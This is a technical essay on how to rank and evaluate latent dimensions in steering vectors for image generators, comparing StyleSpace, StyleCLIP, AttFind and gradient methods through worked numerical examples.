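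*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) analyzes linear problems in which Adam starts from zero. If a vector with components of equal size solves the problem, and its signs match those of the first downhill step, Adam converges to that vector. Here the vector is about (0.248, 0.248). Its components are equal, although z₁ contributes about 2.48 to the brightness and z₂ about 0.025.

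They also constructed a classification problem in which only one feature helps to label new examples. The other features are either constant or specific to one training example. Adaptive methods such as Adam gave every feature that occurred in training a weight of the same size, and the resulting classifier put all new examples in the same class. Plain gradient descent made no errors on new examples under mild conditions. The problem is artificial, but it shows that relevant and irrelevant features can have weights of the same size.

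With noisy gradients, Adam can even give a larger component to the dimension with the smaller average gradient. Suppose one dimension always has a gradient of −0.001, while another alternates between −1.2 and 0.8. The second has an average gradient 200 times as large, but the fraction m̂/√v̂ has a size of 1 for the first dimension and averages about 0.2 for the second. At the study's learning rate of 0.005, 1,000 updates would move the first component to about 5 and the second to about 1. A component's size therefore partly reflects how consistent the gradient was and how long the search ran.

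Adam's result also depends on the choice of axes, because Adam rescales the step along each axis separately. Wang and Ponce saw this when they searched for latent representations that reproduce given images. Rotating the latent space to line up with the eigenvectors of H improved most of Adam's results. In PGGAN, the average distance from the target fell from 0.207 to 0.179 for photographs of celebrities, but rose from 0.027 to 0.045 for images that PGGAN had generated. Plain gradient descent from corresponding starting points would have given the same images in either set of axes.

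Using Adam removes the main reason to expect small components in dimensions that matter little. This does not show that the watermelon components are misleading, because the perceptual loss compares many features at once and its gradients change during the search.

### The t-test and the sign filter

The watermelon study's t-test is meant to support the fourth premise, that the vector is stable. With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, up to about 50 false positives are expected. A standard correction for the number of tests would reduce this to 0.05 by requiring an average at least about 0.63 standard deviations from zero, instead of 0.28.

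The sign filter, which removes a dimension if it has the same sign in both steering vectors, removes very few of these false positives. If each vector has 50 and the errors are independent, only 2.5 dimensions on average would pass both tests by chance, and about half of those would have matching signs. The filter would therefore remove one or two of the 50. The rest would remain because their component in the other vector is already zero. The later cut to the largest components would probably remove many of them, so the final selection depends heavily on magnitude.

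The larger problem is that a component can be reliably different from zero and still have little effect on the image, and a stricter test would not solve this. Suppose Adam finds a value of about 0.248 for z₂ in every run, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 50 runs, t is about 175, which passes at any reasonable level, but the dimension contributes only 1% of the brightening. Adding runs makes the test easier to pass. With 5,000 runs, an average just 0.028 standard deviations from zero would be enough.

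The test also ignores variation between melons, because all 50 runs use the same images. If one melon gave an average component of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, t would be 57. If five different melons also gave an average of 4, but with a standard deviation of 6 between melons, t would be 1.5, below the 2.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The sign of the component would then be uncertain for the next melon, and more runs on the first melon would not reduce that uncertainty.

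The sign filter is better justified than its effect on false positives suggests. If both searches darken the picture as a side effect, a dimension that controls overall darkness may have the same sign in both vectors, and the filter will then remove it. In the watermelon study, the filter did not remove all of the darkening. It can also remove useful dimensions, because in a nonlinear decoder the two edits start from different places, and raising the same dimension might help both.

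### How surprising is an overlap of four?

The sign filter guarantees that the four dimensions shared by the two final vectors have opposite signs, so only the overlap itself can be evidence. How surprising it is depends on how many dimensions survived the filters, which the study doesn't report. The table shows what to expect from random draws of 20 and 10 dimensions from the same M candidates:

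| Candidates, M | Expected overlap | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | about 1 in 44,000 |
| 300 | 0.67 | about 1 in 420 |
| 100 | 2 | about 1 in 9 |

With several hundred survivors, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100, the overlap would be unremarkable.

Even an overlap larger than chance would produce may reflect the large scale of a few dimensions instead of rot. Learning a vector for something unrelated, such as a sideways shift of the picture, could test this. If dimensions 239 and 922 again had the largest components, the reason would probably be their scale or their general influence on the image.

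### Testing a ranking by decoding

Magnitude ranking may still be useful if its premises don't hold exactly, because we can check the result with the decoder. If keeping only the 20 largest components still makes a fresh melon look rotten, those 20 are enough for the edit, whatever the units or the optimiser. To support the ranking, though, we also need to compare them with other sets of 20.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that a steering vector with up to about 40% of its components removed at random kept most of its effect on how often a language model refuses requests. The watermelon study kept only 1% or 2% of components, so it needs its own comparison with random sets of that size.

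A fair test on the watermelon vectors could go as follows:

1. Keep the 20 largest components, set the rest to zero and note the length of the resulting vector.
2. Draw 20 dimensions at random from those that passed the filters. Keep the steering vector's own values there and rescale them to the same length.
3. Apply both vectors to fresh frames that played no part in choosing the settings, and decode.
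4. Measure the perceptual distance from real rotten frames and the change in the background.
5. Repeat the random draw 999 times and see how many random sets do better than the largest components.

Drawing the random set from the dimensions that survive the filters separates the effect of magnitude from that of the filters. Equal length matters because a longer vector generally changes the picture more, but it can make a random set overshoot if the set includes sensitive dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, the target is to brighten the pixel by 2.5. The largest component alone, (0, 5), brightens it by 0.5, while a vector of the same length in the other dimension, (5, 0), brightens it by 50. Shortening the second vector to (0.25, 0) reaches the target exactly, so each set should be tried at several strengths and judged at its best one.

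Wang and Ponce ran a related check that ranked directions by sensitivity. They took other researchers' steering vectors for a PGGAN with 512 latent dimensions, kept only the parts along the 60 most sensitive directions and decoded the results. The edits looked very similar to the originals. When they kept only the one to three directions that each vector matched most closely, the images differed more, but the intended change still seemed to be present. They judged the results by eye. The experiment supports the idea that a few directions can produce most of an edit, but it doesn't show whether a few single dimensions can, because the selected directions are mixtures of latent dimensions.

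## Ranking dimensions by deviation or by measured effect

A large component of a steering vector may reflect the units of the latent dimension or the search method instead of the dimension's importance. Researchers have ranked dimensions in two other ways, mostly in StyleGAN. They measure how far a dimension's values in images with the attribute deviate from its usual values, or they change the dimension and measure the effect on the generated image. Measuring deviation takes less computation but doesn't involve the decoder, so a dimension can deviate strongly without affecting the image.

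### Deviation from the average in StyleSpace

To find the channels of style space, S, that control an attribute such as gray hair, Wu and colleagues start with a few faces that have it. They compare each channel's value s in these examples with the channel's mean μᵖ and standard deviation σᵖ over all generated faces:

δ = (s − μᵖ) / σᵖ

A δ of 2 means that the value is two standard deviations above average. If m is the mean of δ over the examples and d is its standard deviation, the channel's relevance score is

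θ = |m| / d

A channel therefore scores highly if it deviates by a similar amount in every example. Here are three invented channels with three examples each:

| Channel | Usual mean and standard deviation | Values in the examples | Raw deviation | m | d | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 40 | 50, 90, 130 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 10 and 2 | 11, 16, 21 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

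A ranks first by raw deviation, which resembles a component of a difference-of-means vector. C ranks first by the standardised deviation m, and B ranks first by the score θ because B's values are the most consistent.

The standardisation has no effect on θ, because m and d are both divided by σᵖ, which cancels in the ratio. For channel B, calculating θ in the channel's own units gives (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4. The score is independent of units because it divides by the spread among the examples.

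With n examples, θ√n is the t statistic for the difference between the examples' mean and the usual mean. The watermelon study's t-test has the same form but uses the spread across training runs on the same pictures. Because θ uses the spread across different faces, a high score suggests that new faces with the attribute will show the same deviation.

A consistent deviation can come from a related attribute, as can a difference of means. For gray hair, Wu and colleagues list glasses, gender, wrinkles and beards as related attributes.

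### Does each channel control one attribute?

Wu and colleagues infer control from deviation because single channels of S mostly seem to have separate effects. To compare the latent spaces, they generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes for which more than 5% of faces were positive and more than 5% negative. For each one, they selected the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest. They then trained models on half of these faces to predict the attributes from the latent representation, tested them on the other half and calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

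- Disentanglement is high if each latent dimension captures at most one attribute.
- Completeness is high if at most one latent dimension captures each attribute.
- Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

| Latent space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S predict the attributes almost equally well, so they differ mainly in how they arrange the information. In a separate comparison with W+, S had the higher disentanglement, 0.63 to 0.54. S scored below its earlier 0.75 because that comparison used different images and attributes. The scores depend on the faces and classifiers used as well as on the latent space.

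They also measure prediction, which doesn't establish control. For that, Wu and colleagues had to change the channels and look at the faces.

### How often the top-ranked channel works

For each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 examples and ranked the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps, leaving out the other 3,040, which affect only colour. They then examined the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute on its own. For 14 of these 16, the top-ranked channel did so.

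The exceptions were sideburns, where the working channel ranked second, and hats, where it ranked seventh. The entry for hats in the related attributes column is "nothing change", which apparently means that the six higher-ranked channels had no visible effect, even though their deviations were more consistent.

The figure of 14 out of 16 leaves out the attributes for which none of the top 30 channels worked. Across all 26 attributes, the top-ranked channel worked for 14, or 54%. Some of the others may have no channel of their own. Wu and colleagues found none for "young", but they did find separate channels for wrinkles, eyeglasses and gray hair, which all vary with age. But a different search found working channels for arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, which ranking by θ had missed.

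In this other search, Wu and colleagues measure where in the image each channel acts. They calculate how strongly each part of the image responds to a small change in the channel, then compare the most responsive area with regions, such as the hair and mouth, marked by a segmentation network. A channel counts as local if it acts mainly on the same region in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often on that region as on any other. In the face model, 1,871 channels met this standard.

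Combining the two searches reduces the number of examples needed. For sideburns, smiling and gray hair, Wu and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 20 and 30 examples. They counted a set as a success if the five channels with the highest θ included one they had already verified. When they considered only channels local to the relevant region, the success rate exceeded 92% with 20 examples.

This result is unlikely to be due to chance. About 390 channels act mainly on hair, and only one of the verified channels controls gray hair, so five random hair channels would include it about 1.3% of the time. But all three attributes were among the 16 with a known working channel, and restricting the channels to a region uses the generator's response. The result therefore supports combining deviation with a measured effect more strongly than it supports using deviation alone.

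### Measuring each channel's effect with CLIP

Patashnik and colleagues rank the channels of S by changing them one at a time. They measure the result with CLIP, which turns both images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. A user describes the edit with a pair of texts, such as "a sports car" and "a car". Patashnik and colleagues insert each text into 80 sentence templates, average the embeddings and subtract one average from the other. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a target direction t. The relevance of channel c is

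R_c = the average of e_c · t

Here e_c is the change in the image's embedding when the channel moves from five standard deviations below its starting value to five above. The dot product measures how much of this change is in the target direction. Patashnik and colleagues average it over 100 pairs of images and build the steering vector from the results:

v_c = R_c if |R_c| ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

The threshold β determines how many channels remain. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for gray hair and one for wrinkles. The target direction for "gray hair" might be (0.8, 0.6), because texts about gray hair often also describe older people.

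| Channel | Change in the embedding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| A: grayer hair | (0.5, 0) | 0.40 |
| B: more wrinkles | (0, 0.3) | 0.18 |
| C: grayer hair and smoother skin | (0.3, −0.4) | 0 |

Channel C changes the embedding as much as A does, but at right angles to the target. With β = 0.1, the steering vector is (0.40, 0.18, 0) and adds wrinkles to the face. With β = 0.3, it is (0.40, 0, 0) and changes only the hair.

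In the edits for gray hair, a high threshold changed only the hair colour, while a lower one also changed the wrinkles and the shape of the face. A high threshold also weakens the edit, so Patashnik and colleagues suggest a lower one for attributes that involve several channels, such as age.

The magnitude of each component in this kind of steering vector is a measured effect, so ranking components by size is much easier to justify than in a vector from gradient descent. But the size of the test step matters, since a channel's effect over ten standard deviations may differ from its effect in a moderate edit. The method also assumes that the difference between two texts points in the same direction in CLIP's space as the difference between the corresponding images.

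The measurements take about four hours on one GPU, but Patashnik and colleagues make them only once for each generator because e_c doesn't depend on the text. Each later edit takes 72 milliseconds. The threshold still has to be set, and *DeltaEdit* (2023) criticises the method for requiring manual tuning for each text prompt. *StyleMC* (2021) replaces the channel-by-channel measurements with a search for a whole direction in S. The search uses a CLIP loss, a penalty for changing the person's identity, and only 128 generated images.

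### AttFind, step by step

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman et al., 2021) introduces StylEx, a system for explaining classifiers. StylEx looks for visible attributes that lead a classifier to label a face "old" or a leaf "sick". It produces counterfactual images, each showing how the classifier's output would change if one attribute were different.

StylEx first trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder, so it can edit real photographs. The generator receives the classifier's output along with the latent representation. Training also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original image and the reconstruction. Without this penalty, the generator might omit details that affect the classifier's output, such as small signs of disease in a picture of a retina.

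The second part of the system, an algorithm called AttFind, searches the generator's style space. Let C_y(x) be the classifier's score for class y, before its conversion to a probability. AttFind works as follows:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not assign to class y.
2. Raise one style coordinate in each image, generate the new image x̃ and record the change in the score, C_y(x̃) − C_y(x). Do the same after lowering the coordinate, and repeat this for every coordinate.
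3. Average the changes over the images, separately for raising and lowering.
4. If both averages for a coordinate are positive, set both to zero.
5. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
6. Remove the images in which this one change raised the score by more than a threshold t.
7. Return to step 2 with the remaining images and coordinates. Stop when no images are left or when the list of coordinates is long enough.

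Suppose y is "rotten", t is 1, and the search starts with three fresh melons and four coordinates. Each melon's column shows how much raising each coordinate changes the score.

| Coordinate | Melon 1 | Melon 2 | Melon 3 | Average, raised | Average, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

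Raising C has the largest average effect, but lowering C also raises the score, so AttFind sets both of C's averages to zero and selects raising A instead. Raising A is enough to explain melons 1 and 2, so AttFind removes them, leaving only melon 3. If lowering C also raises melon 3's score, AttFind selects raising B next. Ranking by the averages alone would have put D ahead of B, although D affects the same melons as A and has no effect on melon 3.

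Lang and colleagues discard coordinates such as C because the direction of their effect is inconsistent. This may happen because moving the coordinate either way distorts the picture, and the classifier responds to the distortion. But the rule could also remove an attribute whose normal value lies in the middle. For example, a leaf might look sick if it is too pale or too dark.

The watermelon study's sign filter has a similar purpose, but it compares the components of two separately trained steering vectors, whereas AttFind compares two measured effects of the same coordinate. StyleCLIP has no separate rule for this, but if raising and lowering a channel change the embedding in the same way, the two images have nearly the same embedding and the channel's relevance is close to zero.

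AttFind's list applies to a whole set of images. To explain the classification of a single image, Lang and colleagues measure the effect of each listed attribute on that image and show the attributes with the largest effects. Alternatively, they add one change at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest effect given those already made, until the classifier's decision flips. In one picture of a sick leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together made the classifier label it healthy.

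### StylEx against StyleSpace selection

To test the selected coordinates, Lang and colleagues changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped. They compared three systems. Two used an ordinary StyleGAN2, one with a selection method like Wu and colleagues' and the other with AttFind. The third, the full StylEx system, used AttFind with a generator trained for the classifier.

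| Classifier | StyleSpace selection | AttFind, ordinary generator | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Nearly all of the improvement for faces comes from the selection rule, while most or all of the improvement for wild cats and retinas comes from the special training. The ordinary retina generator produced only images that were classified as healthy, so no ranking of its coordinates could have helped. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes rarely changed the classifier's decision, but 40 did so in 94% of the images.

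The test favours AttFind because it measures the same quantity that AttFind uses to select coordinates. The StyleSpace method selects channels that differ between the classes, whether or not the classifier responds to them. The low flip rates show that changing these channels often doesn't change the classifier's decision, but they don't measure how well the channels control an attribute that people would recognise.

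Lang and colleagues therefore ran two user studies. In one, participants saw two animations of the same attribute changing, then picked which of two other animations showed that attribute. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier | StyleSpace selection | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.650 | 0.933 |

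StylEx did much better than StyleSpace selection on three classifiers and about equally well on leaves. The two tests gave different results for leaves, where the channels from StyleSpace selection were easy to recognise but flipped the classifier's decision in only 14.6% of images.

In the other study, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses". This was true of fewer than half of the coordinates from StyleSpace selection.

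Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the system in different software and loaded the original trained weights for the age classifier. AttFind found the same top attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. This confirms the search but not the training, which they did not have time to test fully. In their recognition study, 30 participants scored 0.94 for gender and 0.978 for age, similar to the original results. Participants agreed less on how to describe the coordinates. At least 70% used the same word for eight of the ten, but the most common word reached only 30% and 37% for the other two.

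A second replication, also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained new models on three datasets at low resolution. A study with 54 participants broadly supported the original claims. But image quality fell as more attributes changed, which is a reason for caution about flips that need ten changes.

### Ranking by classifier gradients

AttFind has to generate two new images for every coordinate in every image. Backpropagation is much faster, because one pass through the classifier and the generator gives the slope of the score for all the channels at once. Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, rank the channels of S by

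g_c = the average of ∂F/∂s_c

where F is the classifier's score for the attribute, s_c is the value of channel c and the average is over 20 to 50 images that have the attribute. They choose the layer with the strongest response and edit one or more of its top channels.

This formula brings back the problem of units. Suppose channel A's slope averages 2.0 across three images and channel B's averages 0.5, so A ranks first. If A usually varies by 0.1 and B by 4, a typical change in A raises the score by 0.2, while one in B raises it by 2.0. Multiplying each slope by the channel's standard deviation would correct this. Yan and colleagues use the standard deviation to set the length of an edit to a single channel, but their ranking formula doesn't include it.

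A gradient also describes only a very small step. It can't identify a coordinate like C in the melon example, which raises the score when moved further in either direction. And the method calculates slopes at images that already have the attribute, while steering usually starts from images without it.

Yan and colleagues report that their method makes cleaner edits than StyleSpace. They measure this by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes, a ratio adapted from Wu and colleagues' Attribute Dependency measure. With one channel, their method scored 7.31 for eyeglasses, compared with 0.53 for StyleSpace, and 8.42 for smiling, compared with 2.46. The two methods tied at 8.03 for black hair.

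These comparisons are hard to reconcile with the published lists of channels. For smiling, both papers rank channel 501 in layer 6 first. If both edits used it, the gap in the scores must come from the length or direction of the edits, not from the ranking. Otherwise, the baseline didn't use the channel that Wu and colleagues had verified. Yan and colleagues also state that StyleSpace fails to find channels for eyeglasses, but Wu and colleagues list four, two of which Yan and colleagues also list.

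The claim that the gradient method is faster than StyleSpace applies only to StyleSpace's search by region, which needs a gradient map for each channel. Calculating θ doesn't require gradients.

### A high rank doesn't guarantee the best set

All these rules score dimensions one at a time, although a steering vector often changes several together. Research on language models suggests that the highest-scoring dimensions may not make the best set. This research uses sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers often choose features for steering by ranking how differently they activate in texts with and without the desired behaviour, much as θ ranks channels by deviation.

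*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared the top 100 features with 32 other sets, each made up of the top 50 and 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100.

This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it may seem, because a partly random set still shares about 75 features with the top 100 on average, and the best of 32 attempts can win by luck. In another experiment, which aimed to make the model's text less toxic, mixing high-ranked and random features worked less well than using the plain ranking. With features ranked by their difference in mean activation, the mixture succeeded 66.97% of the time and the plain ranking 68.57%. The plain ranking also beat the mixture under the three other ranking methods.

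Replacing some features with close neighbours of the high-ranked ones raised the success rate to 70.22%. Liu and colleagues explain this by feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features score high and others low even when they have similar effects on the output, so the ranking missed useful features, although it was better than chance.

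Measuring effects can improve such a ranking. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scored features by whether they changed the model's output in the expected way. Removing low-scoring features improved steering more than removing random sets of the same size. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first shortlisted 300 features by how much more often they activate in relevant prompts, then discarded those that barely change the model's output.

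### Costs and assumptions

| Rule | What it needs | Main computation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleSpace's θ | 10 to 30 images with the attribute | Averages of latent representations | A channel that deviates consistently controls the attribute |
| StyleCLIP's relevance | CLIP and a pair of texts | Four hours per generator, then milliseconds per edit | Text and image differences align in CLIP's space |
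| AttFind | A classifier and images outside the target class | Two new images per coordinate and image | The classifier's score reflects the attribute |
| Classifier gradients | A classifier and 20 to 50 images with the attribute | One backward pass per image | Slopes predict larger changes, and units are comparable |

Training StylEx takes far more computation than running AttFind. Van de Geijn and colleagues needed about a minute to run AttFind on one image of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original StylEx training took about a week on eight GPUs, and every new classifier requires new training. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists the computation needed for training and the need for people to label the attributes as StylEx's main drawbacks. A more recent method, in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), also ranks directions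 by changing them and checking a classifier's response. It saves time by testing each edit on the latent representation first and decoding only the edits that pass.

A measured effect also depends on the accuracy of the classifier used to measure it. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man because it had learned to associate lipstick with women. With such a classifier, AttFind might select a coordinate that makes a face more feminine without adding lipstick. This would correctly explain the classifier, which was the aim of StylEx, but would mislead us about how the generator produces lipstick.

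Van de Geijn and colleagues point out that AttFind should work on autoencoders in general, which would include the watermelon autoencoder. Raising and lowering each of that autoencoder's 1,000 latent dimensions in all 104 good frames would mean decoding 208,000 very small images. The perceptual distance to the rotten frames could replace the classifier's score. If dimensions 239 and 922 ranked near the top, their large components would have support from a measurement that doesn't depend on how the search found the vector.

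## How well a steering vector controls an attribute

A steering vector can reliably add eyeglasses to faces and still give poor control, for instance if it also ages each face by twenty years. Good control requires four things:

1. The attribute changes.
2. It changes by the amount wanted.
3. Other attributes stay the same.
4. The picture remains plausible.

At a strength of zero, any vector has no side effects and doesn't reduce realism, because it doesn't change the image. Side effects and realism can therefore only be compared between vectors that change the target attribute by the same amount.

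### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually check whether an attribute changes by scoring the image with a classifier before and after the edit. Shen and colleagues call this re-scoring and average the change over 2,000 generated faces. Scoring the other attributes as well reveals the edit's side effects.

The amount of change is harder to control, because the same strength can affect two images differently. *Enjoy Your Editing* (2021) trains directions so that a step of a given size changes a network's estimate of the attribute by a matching amount. Wu and colleagues instead search for the right strength for each image. They set a target change in the classifier's score, then narrow the range of strengths until the change is within 0.05 standard deviations of the target. They drop an image if 20 attempts aren't enough.

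For faces, researchers also use a face recognition network to check whether the edited image still shows the same person. Shen and colleagues measured identity change in PGGAN on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and found 0.61 for gender edits, 0.55 for eyeglasses and 0.24 for smiles. Some of this change is unavoidable. Eyeglasses make people harder to recognise in real life too, so even a perfect eyeglasses edit might score well above zero.

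Plausibility is mostly a matter of human judgement. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), people rated how fake each generated face looked, and the researchers discarded any face rated "likely fake" or worse on average.

### When the judge is a classifier

A classifier learns from photographs in which attributes occur together, so its score for one attribute can partly reflect another. Suppose a gray hair classifier's score is 0.7 times the grayness of the hair plus 0.3 times the amount of wrinkling. An edit that increases only grayness by 1 raises the score by 0.7. An edit that increases both by 1 raises it by 1.0, so the edit with the side effect seems stronger. Increasing only wrinkling by 1 raises the score by 0.3, although the hair hasn't changed.

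The problem is worse if the same classifier also labelled the images used to find the vector. The vector may then add wrinkles because the classifier confuses them with gray hair, and the test will count those wrinkles as gray hair.

Wu and colleagues found that classifiers could miss gray hair on women, just as they missed lipstick on men. But the score still tended to move in the right direction as the attribute got stronger, so they measure the change in the score instead of the yes-or-no result. They also use the raw score, called the logit, because the probability computed from it would differ little between light and heavy lipstick. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points.

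Very strong edits produce unrealistic images, for which the classifiers give unexpected scores. The scores also shift slightly when only fine texture changes. To measure this noise, Wu and colleagues included a control group of images with the same latent representation but different random texture.

Balakrishnan and colleagues paid people to label the images instead of using a classifier, because a classifier's confusions would affect the vectors. Five people rated each of eight properties in 13,000 generated faces. The 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total, and took about ten hours. The raters mostly agreed with one another but sometimes disagreed with the edit. For example, they labelled one face as male although the researchers had steered it towards female. In such cases, the researchers used the human label. Human labels record how a face looks to other people,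 which is what most edits aim to change.

### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues combine the side effects into one number, Attribute Dependency (AD). For a target attribute t and k other attributes, it is

mean-AD = the average over images of (1/k) Σᵢ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ)

where the sum covers every attribute i except t. Δlᵢ is the change in the classifier's logit for attribute i, and σ(lᵢ) is the standard deviation of that logit over a large set of generated images. Dividing by σ(lᵢ) puts all the attributes on the same scale. Lower values are better.

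An average over many attributes can hide a serious side effect. Wu and colleagues used 31 attributes, so k, the number of attributes other than the edited one, is 30. If an edit changes one of these by 1.2 standard deviations and leaves the other 29 alone, its mean-AD is 0.04. An edit that changes all 30 by an unnoticeable 0.04 has the same mean-AD. Wu and colleagues also report max-AD, which uses the largest change in each image instead of the average. It would be 1.2 for the first edit and 0.04 for the second.

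They used both measures to compare single StyleSpace channels with InterFaceGAN's classifier normals and GANSpace's principal components on gender, gray hair and lipstick. They started with images that had little of the target attribute and raised it by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 standard deviation. All three methods edited the same 3,000 images, which included only those where the strength search succeeded for every method.

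StyleSpace had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every amount of change, as well as lower max-AD. It also changed the person's identity least. Stronger edits, of 1.5 standard deviations, made the differences visible:

| Method | Gray hair | Lipstick |
|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | Added wrinkles | Sometimes changed the person's identity |
| GANSpace | Aged the rest of the face | Changed the lightness of the face |
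| StyleSpace | Appeared to change only the hair | Appeared to change only the lips |

The StyleSpace gender edit kept the hairstyle and barely altered the face, yet clearly changed the apparent gender.

Two edits can change the classifier's score equally without changing the attribute equally. With the invented gray hair classifier, an edit that also adds wrinkles reaches the same score with less gray hair. This favors vectors with side effects, so it probably doesn't explain StyleSpace's lead.

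The choice of attributes is a bigger limitation. A single channel controls each of the three, so the results don't show how well StyleSpace would control an attribute such as "young", which needs several channels. GANSpace is also at a disadvantage because it finds its directions without labels.

### Where side effects come from

Many side effects begin in the training photographs. Older men wear eyeglasses more often than young women do, and a generator trained on such photographs reproduces the pattern. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* measured it in 500,000 PGGAN faces and compared it with the overlap between the steering vectors:

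| Attributes | Correlation between scores | Cosine similarity of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Pose and smile | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The two columns are close because the correlation between two attributes' scores equals the cosine similarity of their vectors, n₁ᵀn₂, when the latent dimensions are independent with a variance of 1 and each score is proportional to nᵀz for a unit vector n. In a space like Z, correlated attributes and overlapping directions are therefore largely the same problem.

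The overlap doesn't predict the size of each side effect, though. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but Shen and colleagues found that adding eyeglasses in PGGAN raised the age score a lot, while making a face older hardly affected eyeglasses. This may be because a face either has eyeglasses or doesn't, so a small push towards them usually doesn't add them.

The examples used to find a vector can also cause side effects. *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the PGGAN faces with eyeglasses were old men, while most of those without were young women. A vector computed from these groups would therefore also change age and gender. The same can happen with a single contrastive pair if the two pictures differ in more than the intended attribute, which may have contributed to the darker backgrounds in the watermelon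 study.

*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) reports that changing an attribute of one subject in an image generated by a diffusion model can also change the rest of the image, because the model has learned which things tend to appear together. Applying the edit only after the first few denoising steps substantially reduced this effect.

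### Subtracting the unwanted part

If two vectors overlap, a simple remedy is to subtract the shared part. Let v be the steering vector and u a vector of length 1 for the attribute that should stay the same. The projected vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Shen and colleagues call this conditional manipulation. Suppose v = (3, 4, 0) makes a face older and u = (0, 0.8, 0.6) makes it more male. Then:

- The overlap v · u is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.
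- The part to subtract is 3.2u = (0, 2.56, 1.92).
- The projected vector is v′ = (3, 1.44, −1.92).

The new vector is perpendicular to u, since 1.44 × 0.8 − 1.92 × 0.6 = 0. If the gender score depends only on the position along u, the edit no longer changes it. But if the age score depends on the position along v, v′ has only 59% of the original effect on age, and restoring the full effect requires multiplying the strength by 1.7. The step then has length 6.5 instead of 5, so it is more likely to leave the region where the generator makes plausible images. The third component, which was zero, is now larger in magnitude than the second, so projection can also change which latent dimensions seem important.

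Balakrishnan and colleagues used a version of this method that makes each vector perpendicular to those for all the other attributes. Before this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, and afterwards it didn't. They were using the faces to find out what causes errors in gender classifiers, and if the hair vector had also changed the apparent gender, they couldn't have told which change caused the errors. In ordinary photographs, the classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. With steered faces, the errors for women rose when their hair was shorter, while skin tone had no consistent effect.

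Projection can remove a wanted change if the part the two vectors share belongs to the attribute. Gray hair is part of looking old, so projecting a gray hair vector out of an age vector gives wrinkled faces without gray hair. Some users may want this, but it is a different edit from ageing.

Projecting out a second vector can also go wrong if that vector has side effects of its own. Suppose an autoencoder's decoder uses z₁ for age and z₂ for masculinity, so the correct age vector is (1, 0). If the older people in the training photographs are more often men, the difference of means might be (1, 0.5) for age and (0.5, 1) for masculinity. Projecting the second out of the first gives (0.6, −0.3), which ages the face 40% less than before and makes it more feminine.

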